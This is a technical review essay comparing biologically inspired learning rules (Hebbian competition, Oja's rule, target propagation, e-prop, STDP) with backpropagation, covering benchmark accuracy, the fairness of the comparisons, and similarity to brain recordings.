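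The network had three convolutional layers. In the Hebbian version, these layers learned without labels for one epoch and then stayed frozen while gradient descent trained a linear classifier on top for 20 epochs. The backpropagation version trained every layer for 20 epochs. In "hard" competition, only the most active unit at each position in the image learns. *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback* (Journé et al., 2022) introduced "soft" competition, in which the other units learn too, but in the opposite direction. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over five runs.

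| Network | Average over the last ten epochs | Final epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 75.2 | 76.9 |
| Hebbian, hard competition | 75.2 | 75.6 |
| Hebbian, soft competition | 77.5 | 79.5 |

The figure of 75.2% is an average over the second half of training, which penalises a network that is still improving. If one network climbs steadily from 73% to 77% while another stays at 75%, their averages are equal, but the first is more accurate by the end. By the final epoch, backpropagation was 1.3 points ahead of hard competition. Nimmo and Mondragón counted this as no difference because the p-value was 0.035 and they had set a strict significance threshold of 1%. At the usual 5% threshold, backpropagation's lead would have been significant.

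The networks were also prepared unequally. The tied network combined mechanisms that had done well on the CIFAR-10 test images in a comparison of many Hebbian variants, and it had separate settings for each layer. The backpropagation network had one configuration and a learning rate of 0.001. Only the networks with hard competition received whitened images, in which correlations between pixels have been removed. Journé and colleagues had designed the architecture for Hebbian learning.

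Soft competition beat backpropagation by 2.5 points at the final epoch, without whitening, and the difference was significant at the 1% level. This is the paper's strongest result, though another received more publicity. In this network and on this schedule, Hebbian features were at least as good as those from backpropagation, and they were learned in one pass through unlabelled images.

Ordinary residual networks trained from scratch with backpropagation exceed 95% on CIFAR-10, roughly 20 points above the tied result on the shared three-layer architecture. The tie therefore shows that a Hebbian rule can learn useful features in three layers, but it doesn't show that the rule can replace backpropagation in the networks people use. Nimmo and Mondragón acknowledge that backpropagation gains more from extra layers and longer training.

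Hard competition has worked especially poorly with extra layers. When Nimmo and Mondragón rebuilt an earlier network of this type, it scored 59.7% with three convolutional layers and 52.8% with four. Soft competition works better in deeper networks, but Journé and colleagues reached only 27.3% on ImageNet with it, compared with about 70% for an 18-layer residual network trained by backpropagation. More biological realism did not help either. A version with only excitatory weights, which also used a type of convolution that needs less computation, scored 67.3%.

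None of these networks learned their classes in sequence. The Hebbian layers were trained on all ten classes mixed together and then frozen. A continual learning test of the rule would have to keep training these layers as new classes arrived.

### A gap of 3.7 points

A Hebbian rule from March 2026 at first appears almost as close to backpropagation. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026) report in *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* that it came within about 3.7% of backpropagation in a network with the same hidden layer.

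The hidden layers use the same competitive rule as in the audiovisual study. The output layer adds weight perturbation, which makes small random changes to the weights, then moves them further in the same direction if the loss falls and in the opposite direction if it rises. This requires only a single loss value for the whole network, rather than an error signal for each unit, but it is slow because most random changes help little. With the same amount of training as an earlier Hebbian benchmark, the network reached only 88% accuracy on MNIST.

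The gap of 3.7 points belongs to one particular comparison, the first row of this table.

| Test | Hebbian rule (%) | Backpropagation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer, no negative weights | 90.8 | 94.5 |
| MNIST, ten hidden layers, no negative weights | 91.3 | 11.4 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 95.5 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer, no negative weights | 34.0 | 36.3 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 46.1 | 55.3 |

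Banning negative weights lowers backpropagation's accuracy by about 4 points on MNIST and 19 on CIFAR-10. Without the ban, the gap between the rule and backpropagation on CIFAR-10 is 9 points. The figure "3.7% below backpropagation" is too optimistic as a general measure of the rule.

The second row repeats a pattern from the audiovisual study, where backpropagation also collapsed in deep networks without negative weights. The Hebbian rule's stability is useful in networks that must obey that restriction. But its accuracy rose by only half a point between one and ten hidden layers, and ImageNet requires a rule that gains accuracy from added depth.

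The rule did better than backpropagation when trained on very little data. After seeing one image of each digit, it reached 45 to 55% accuracy, depending on the images. Inoue and colleagues again ran the test without negative weights, which hurts backpropagation. A test against unrestricted backpropagation would be more informative about learning from few examples in general.

### Oja's rule and the missing aids

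*Oja's plasticity rule overcomes challenges of training neural networks under biological constraints* (Shervani-Tabar, Mirhoseini and Rosenbaum, 2025) gives a more careful defence of the claim that biological rules learn better from scarce data. The paper points out that modern training depends on many aids besides backpropagation. This training averages gradients over batches of examples, uses optimisers with momentum, normalises the activity in each layer and starts from carefully scaled weights. A brain probably has no exact equivalent of these aids, and it learns from one experience at a time.

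They therefore trained networks on 5,000 MNIST images, one by one, in a single pass, without momentum or normalisation. To backpropagation they added a version of Oja's rule for a whole layer:

ΔW = −θ₁ e xᵀ + θ₂(y xᵀ − y yᵀW).

Here x is the activity entering the layer, y is the activity leaving it, e is the error from backpropagation, and the θ's are learning rates. The addition made accuracy slightly worse in a five-layer network but markedly better in a ten-layer network.

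The reason lies in the size of the signals. If each layer shrinks its input to 70% of its size, five layers leave 17% of the signal and ten leave less than 3%. Oja's term counteracts this. In a linear layer, it reduces the difference between x and WᵀWx, its reconstruction from the layer's output. If that difference reaches zero, then

‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = xᵀx = ‖x‖²,

so the signal leaves the layer exactly as large as it entered. Shervani-Tabar and colleagues found that activity also stayed much closer to its original size in their nonlinear networks. When they started a five-layer network from weights that were far too small, backpropagation hardly learned anything, while the combined rule recovered.

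Their strongest claim comes from meta-learning, which adjusted seven coefficients of a learning rule, including one for Oja's term and others for weight decay and for separate feedback weights. When the resulting rule was used to train a new five-layer network to recognise five classes of handwritten characters from 20 images each, one image at a time, it was more accurate than backpropagation.

This rule still sends an error back through the layers, so the experiment does not show that learning can work without credit assignment. Backpropagation also had only one coefficient to adjust, its learning rate, while the new rule had seven. Adding Oja's term to ordinary backpropagation also produced a substantial gain in a ten-layer network, so the benefit seems to come largely from this stabilising term.

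Taking the usual aids away is fair when the question is about brains. If a brain cannot normalise over a batch, a model of the brain shouldn't either, and the experiment shows how a known type of plasticity could do a similar job. Learning from single examples is also realistic for continual learning, where data may arrive as a stream.

The comparison is much less fair as a test of which method learns better, because the experiment removes backpropagation's normalisation and then gives the other rule a normaliser of its own. Some standard aids do not need batches, such as layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity separately for each example. A baseline with layer normalisation and an adaptive optimiser, still learning from one image at a time, would show whether Oja's rule offers anything that these standard methods do not. Until someone runs that baseline, the result supports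 adding Oja's term to a network without such aids more than it supports replacing backpropagation.

### Where biological rules won in a broad comparison

In the 2022 comparison by Gupta and colleagues, which also produced the 20-point Hebbian lead described earlier, Hebbian learning and difference target propagation beat backpropagation by around 16 points on CIFAR-100 when trained on a fifth of the data for 20 epochs. Target propagation stayed ahead even when trained on all the data for 100 epochs.

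They also removed all but the largest 5% of the weights from the fully trained networks and tested the networks again. They left the Hebbian network out of this test because its training already includes pruning.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 65.4 | 37.7 |
| Difference target propagation | 64.2 | 39.1 |
| Feedback alignment | 62.2 | 30.9 |
| Direct feedback alignment | 57.8 | 30.3 |
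| Predictive coding | 56.2 | 26.1 |

Target propagation's lead on CIFAR-100 is small but larger than the variation between runs. The test used the improved version from Meulemans and colleagues, so the method has probably advanced since 2018. However, these networks had only four layers, and the results do not show how the method would perform on ImageNet.

The wins with short training are harder to interpret because backpropagation's learning rate on images started low and was the only one that decreased on a schedule. Feedback alignment used a constant rate five times as high as backpropagation's starting rate, so larger steps may explain at least some of its early lead.

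A test on film reviews avoids part of this problem, since Gupta and colleagues searched for a good learning rate for every rule. When trained on a fifth of the reviews, Hebbian learning beat backpropagation by about 8 points after 20 epochs and 12 after 100. But the rate they chose for backpropagation, 0.001, was the highest the search allowed, so a higher one might have done better. The networks had to classify reviews as positive or negative, where guessing gives 50%, and even with all the data they reached about 65% at most after 20 epochs. If the biological rules still learned faster than better-tuned backpropagation, that would be valuable for continual learning, where a network may see each example only once.

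## Similarity to brain recordings as a test of a learning rule

A biological rule that learns less accurately than backpropagation could still be the better model of the brain. If the brain uses a similar rule, networks trained with the biological rule might develop activity that looks more like brain recordings. Some researchers have reported this similarity as an advantage of biological rules, in addition to reduced forgetting.

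### Two ways to measure similarity

The units of a network do not correspond one to one to recorded neurons, so researchers compare the overall structure of the activity. Procrustes distance treats the activity at each moment as a point, with one coordinate per unit, and rotates one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible. If H holds the network's activity and H̃ the recorded activity, with one row per moment and each column's mean subtracted, the distance is

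θ = min over Q of arccos(⟨H, H̃Q⟩ / (‖H‖ ‖H̃‖)),

where Q can be any rotation or reflection, and ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The overall size of the activity makes no difference.

Suppose the activity of two recorded neurons passes through (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which lie on a circle. A network whose activity goes round a circle twice as large has a distance of 0. If the network's activity instead passes through (2, 0), (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (0, −1), which lie on an ellipse, the distance is 0.32. If it moves back and forth along a line, through (1, 0), (0, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0), the distance is 0.79.

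Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares which stimuli produce similar activity in the brain and in a network. For every pair of images, it calculates a dissimilarity in each system, usually one minus the correlation between the two activity patterns. It then ranks the pairs by dissimilarity in each system and correlates the two rankings. For example, the brain's dissimilarities might be 0.2 for cat and dog, 0.7 for dog and car, and 0.9 for cat and car, while the network's are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4. The rankings are 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2, and their correlation is 0.5.

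### How e-prop shortens the gradient

A recurrent network has connections that loop back, so a weight can affect the output many steps later. Backpropagation through time handles this by treating each time step as another layer and sending errors back through all of them. E-prop approximates the same gradient using information that moves only forward in time.

Write hᵢ(t) for the activity of unit i at time t, and Wᵢⱼ for the weight from unit j to unit i. The exact gradient is

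dL/dWᵢⱼ = Σ [∂L/∂hₗ(t)] [dhₗ(t)/dWᵢⱼ], summed over all units l and times t.

The last factor follows the weight's influence through the whole network, so it depends on every other recurrent weight. E-prop keeps only the influence that stays inside the receiving unit:

eᵢⱼ(t) = ∂hᵢ(t)/∂Wᵢⱼ + [∂hᵢ(t)/∂hᵢ(t−1)] eᵢⱼ(t−1)
ΔWᵢⱼ = −η Σ Iᵢ(t) eᵢⱼ(t), summed over time.

The eligibility trace e is a fading record of how the synapse has affected the neuron it feeds into, and Iᵢ(t) is an instructive signal about that neuron's effect on the error. If 90% of the neuron's activity carries over to the next step, a trace of 1 is still 0.35 after ten steps, so an error at that point can still change the weight. But if the neuron also excited a neighbour that later excited it in return, e-prop ignores that indirect effect.

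### Comparing networks at the same accuracy

*Can Biologically Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules Match BPTT for Neural Similarity?* (Liu, Yang and Cueva, 2025) compared e-prop with backpropagation through time, mainly using two sets of recordings from monkeys. In one (Mante 2013), the monkeys made decisions about moving coloured dots, and in the other (Sussillo 2015), they reached with an arm. Networks trained with each rule learned versions of the same tasks.

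Liu and colleagues measured accuracy and Procrustes distance throughout training and compared the rules at equal accuracy. Networks resemble the recordings more closely as they learn the task, and e-prop usually needs more training to reach a given accuracy. A comparison after equal training could therefore make an e-prop network look less brain-like simply because it had learned less.

The table gives distances for the reaching task at a normalised accuracy of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The gain multiplies the initial recurrent and output weights.

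| Initial gain | Untrained | Backpropagation through time | E-prop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.565 | 0.461 | 0.461 |
| 0.5 | 0.529 | 0.423 | 0.437 |
| 1 | 0.467 | 0.398 | 0.407 |
| 1.5 | 0.508 | 0.428 | 0.432 |

Switching learning rules changes the distance to the recordings by at most 0.014, while changing the starting gain changes it by up to 0.063. An untrained network with a gain of 1 is almost as close to the recordings as a trained network that started with a gain of 0. Anyone who compared two trained networks with different starting weights could easily credit the learning rule with a similarity that existed before training. Liu and colleagues found that architecture could also matter more than the learning rule.

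No difference between the rules in the table is statistically significant, but with four runs per rule this does not show that they are equal. On the reaching task, the error bars of the two rules did not overlap when accuracy was near perfect. Liu and colleagues also split the recorded neurons into two groups and measured the distance between the groups, as a guide to how close a good model could get to the recordings. This test included a third dataset, Hatsopoulos 2007.

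| Dataset | Untrained | Backpropagation through time | E-prop | Two groups of recorded neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sussillo 2015 | 0.498 | 0.406 | 0.411 | 0.373 |
| Mante 2013 | 0.800 | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.704 |
| Hatsopoulos 2007 | 0.538 | 0.395 | 0.442 | 0.401 |

On the first two datasets, e-prop closed 70% and 76% of the gap between an untrained network and the recorded neurons, compared with 74% and 82% for backpropagation through time. On the third, backpropagation through time closed the whole gap and e-prop only 70% of it. E-prop therefore came close to backpropagation through time on the first two datasets but did not beat it on any.

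The near tie is not very surprising, since e-prop uses a shortened version of the same gradient. Node perturbation and evolutionary strategies, two older methods that estimate the gradient from random changes, ended further from the recordings at equal accuracy. Procrustes distance can therefore separate some rules, though not reliably the two that nearly tied.

### Four rules and the human visual system

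Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, used RSA to compare backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) in identical convolutional networks. STDP strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens it when the order is reversed. The effect shrinks as the time between the spikes grows.

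The networks had three convolutional layers and were trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. Backpropagation still trained the fully connected layers on top in the predictive coding and STDP networks. Leutenegger then showed the networks 720 object photographs that three people had viewed in an fMRI scanner, which measures blood oxygen in small volumes of the brain called voxels.

The table gives RSA scores from the corrected version of the study, averaged over five training runs. V1 and V2 are early visual areas, the inferior temporal cortex (IT) is a later one, and the lateral occipital complex (LOC) responds to objects. The last column shows how well each person's data matched the average of the other two.

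| Area | Untrained | Backpropagation | Feedback alignment | Predictive coding | STDP | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.053 | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.027 | 0.051 |
| V2 | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| LOC | −0.003 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| IT | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.021 |

In V1 and V2, the untrained network matched the brain recordings clearly better than backpropagation did. In LOC, backpropagation, predictive coding and STDP all matched the recordings better than the untrained network, but the trained networks did not differ significantly from one another. In IT, no two networks differed significantly.

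Unlike Liu and colleagues, Leutenegger did not match the networks for accuracy. On CIFAR-10, backpropagation reached 75.0%, STDP 57.4%, predictive coding 56.7% and feedback alignment 38.8%. Feedback alignment's low V1 score could therefore reflect poor learning as much as the rule itself. The feedback alignment and STDP networks also started with weights about 2.4 times as large as those of the backpropagation network.

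An untrained network has the same architecture and receives the same images but has learned nothing, so its score can't be due to a learning rule. Both STDP and backpropagation scored below this baseline in V1, so both seem to have made the network less like V1, unless something else was lowering their scores. Without the baseline, STDP's small lead over backpropagation might have looked like evidence that the brain uses STDP.

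### Why the untrained network's lead did not hold up

One problem was that the networks had trained on images 32 pixels wide, but the comparison used images 224 pixels wide. Leutenegger (2026), in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, repeated the test at six sizes. At 32 pixels, the network trained with backpropagation scored 0.046 in V1 and the untrained network scored 0.045. At 224 pixels, the trained network scored 0.023 and the untrained network scored 0.053.

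Shrinking the photographs to 32 pixels and enlarging them again produced a similar gap, so the extra detail did not cause it. The same study found that each image's average brightness alone scored 0.054 in V1. A network can therefore match the best score in the table by representing only brightness.

The larger problem was how the analysis prepared the fMRI data. Some voxels respond more strongly than others to every image, and these consistent differences can dominate the correlations between response patterns. Suppose two images produce the opposite patterns (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) in three voxels. Their dissimilarity is 2, the maximum. If the third voxel's response to every image is 10 higher, the patterns become (1, −1, 10) and (−1, 1, 10), and the dissimilarity falls to 0.06.

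*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, November 2026) tested several ways of removing this profile and added a second dataset with eight people. The table gives the untrained network's V1 score minus that of the network trained with backpropagation.

| Voxel responses normalised | Original dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Over all sessions | +0.030 | −0.012 |
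| Within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |

The original study normalised over all sessions, but each person saw the 720 photographs in a single session, so this did not remove that session's profile from the data. Rescaling the network's units to a common mean and spread also removed the untrained network's lead, and put backpropagation ahead by 0.011. However, with a different measure of dissimilarity, the untrained network still leads in the original dataset, though not in the second.

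Leutenegger also used ridge regression to predict each voxel's response from a network's features. A shared profile cannot distort this test, because the regression fits a separate constant for each voxel. The network trained with backpropagation predicted responses better than the untrained network in both datasets, and better than the networks trained with feedback alignment, predictive coding and STDP in the original dataset. This reverses the advantage claimed for biological rules, although the networks still differed in accuracy. A simple model of brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any of the networks, so these data are a poor test of learning rules at V1.

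A software defect had produced an even more direct claim for biological rules. Leutenegger (2026), in *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment*, reported that predictive coding and STDP preserved similarity to V1 much better than backpropagation did. But the software had normalised the activity of those two networks using the test images themselves, while the others used statistics stored during training. With the defect repaired, predictive coding lost 0.040 in V1 over training, backpropagation 0.031 and STDP 0.018. In this implementation, predictive coding also barely changed its first layer, so the reversed result is weak evidence about predictive coding in general. (The losses also depend on the same disputed choices about image size and normalisation.)

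### Different rules can end in the same place

Even a reliable similarity score would be weak evidence of how the brain learns if it were measured only at the end of training. Two rules can reach nearly the same solution in very different ways, because the task and the architecture limit which solutions work. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their method cannot identify the brain's rule. In 2020, Kunin and colleagues found the same problem with real recordings. Averaged activity from the IT cortex of adult macaques was not enough to distinguish many classes of learning rule, even with the architecture fixed.

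*Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning* (2025) shows that gradient descent can produce signs of Hebbian learning when training includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Near the end of training, the average gradient step has to cancel the decay, so it points along λW, where λ is the strength of the decay. For a linear layer with output y = Wx, the Hebbian update is yxᵀ. Multiplying the matching entries of λW and yxᵀ and adding them gives λ‖Wx‖², which is never negative. The two updates therefore tend to agree, although the network is learning from errors. A Hebbian pattern in a brain recording is thus compatible with both Hebbian learning and gradient descent with weight decay.

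### Watching a rule at work

Recordings made during learning should contain more information about the learning rule. *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea on 1,056 simulated networks. Each network learned by backpropagation with momentum, backpropagation with Adam, feedback alignment or information alignment. The researchers summarised each layer's weights and activity throughout training, then trained classifiers to identify the rule from those summaries.

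With complete, noise-free data, the best classifier identified the learning rule correctly more than 99% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It could distinguish information alignment from backpropagation with momentum by how the networks changed during training, even when both rules reached similar accuracy on ImageNet.

Neuroscientists can record only a tiny, noisy sample of neurons. To imitate this, Nayebi and colleagues sampled 0.003% of a network's units, added heavy noise and had the classifier choose between feedback alignment and information alignment. It was right 82% of the time using activity but only 52% using weights, compared with 50% for guessing. Nayebi and colleagues recommend recording several hundred neurons at widely spaced points during learning. A classifier trained on data from one third of the learning period did worse on the other two thirds.

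The classifier can only identify the four rules it was trained on. If the cortex uses a different rule, such as target learning, the classifier would still output one of those four. An earlier analysis of real recordings, by Lim and colleagues in 2015, had a similar limitation. They assumed that the plasticity rule was Hebbian before inferring it from macaque responses to new and familiar images.

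More recent experiments on real brains have tested narrower predictions. Francioni and colleagues had mice control a pattern on a screen and followed the same neurons over two weeks. Neurons that turned the pattern the wrong way became less active, while those that turned it the right way stayed as active as before. The opposite dendritic signals in the two groups predicted this difference, but the researchers leave open how much the signals change synapses and how much they are part of the brain's moment-to-moment activity.

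*Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* (Daie, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in connections as well as activity. Mice learned within minutes to move a reward within reach by raising the activity of one chosen neuron in the motor cortex. Two simulated networks reproduced the change in activity equally well, one by changing connections within the motor cortex and the other by changing the inputs to it.

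To decide between the two models, Daie and colleagues used light to stimulate small groups of neurons on consecutive days and recorded how neighbouring neurons responded. If a stimulated group and a neighbour had become more correlated in their activity during learning, the connection between them also tended to be stronger afterwards. Only the model with changes inside the motor cortex predicted this. The relationship was weak, with a correlation of 0.06, but it was measured across about 82,000 such pairs. The result shows where some of the learning took place but not which rule was responsible, because Daie and colleagues had trained both simulated networks with backpropagation through time.
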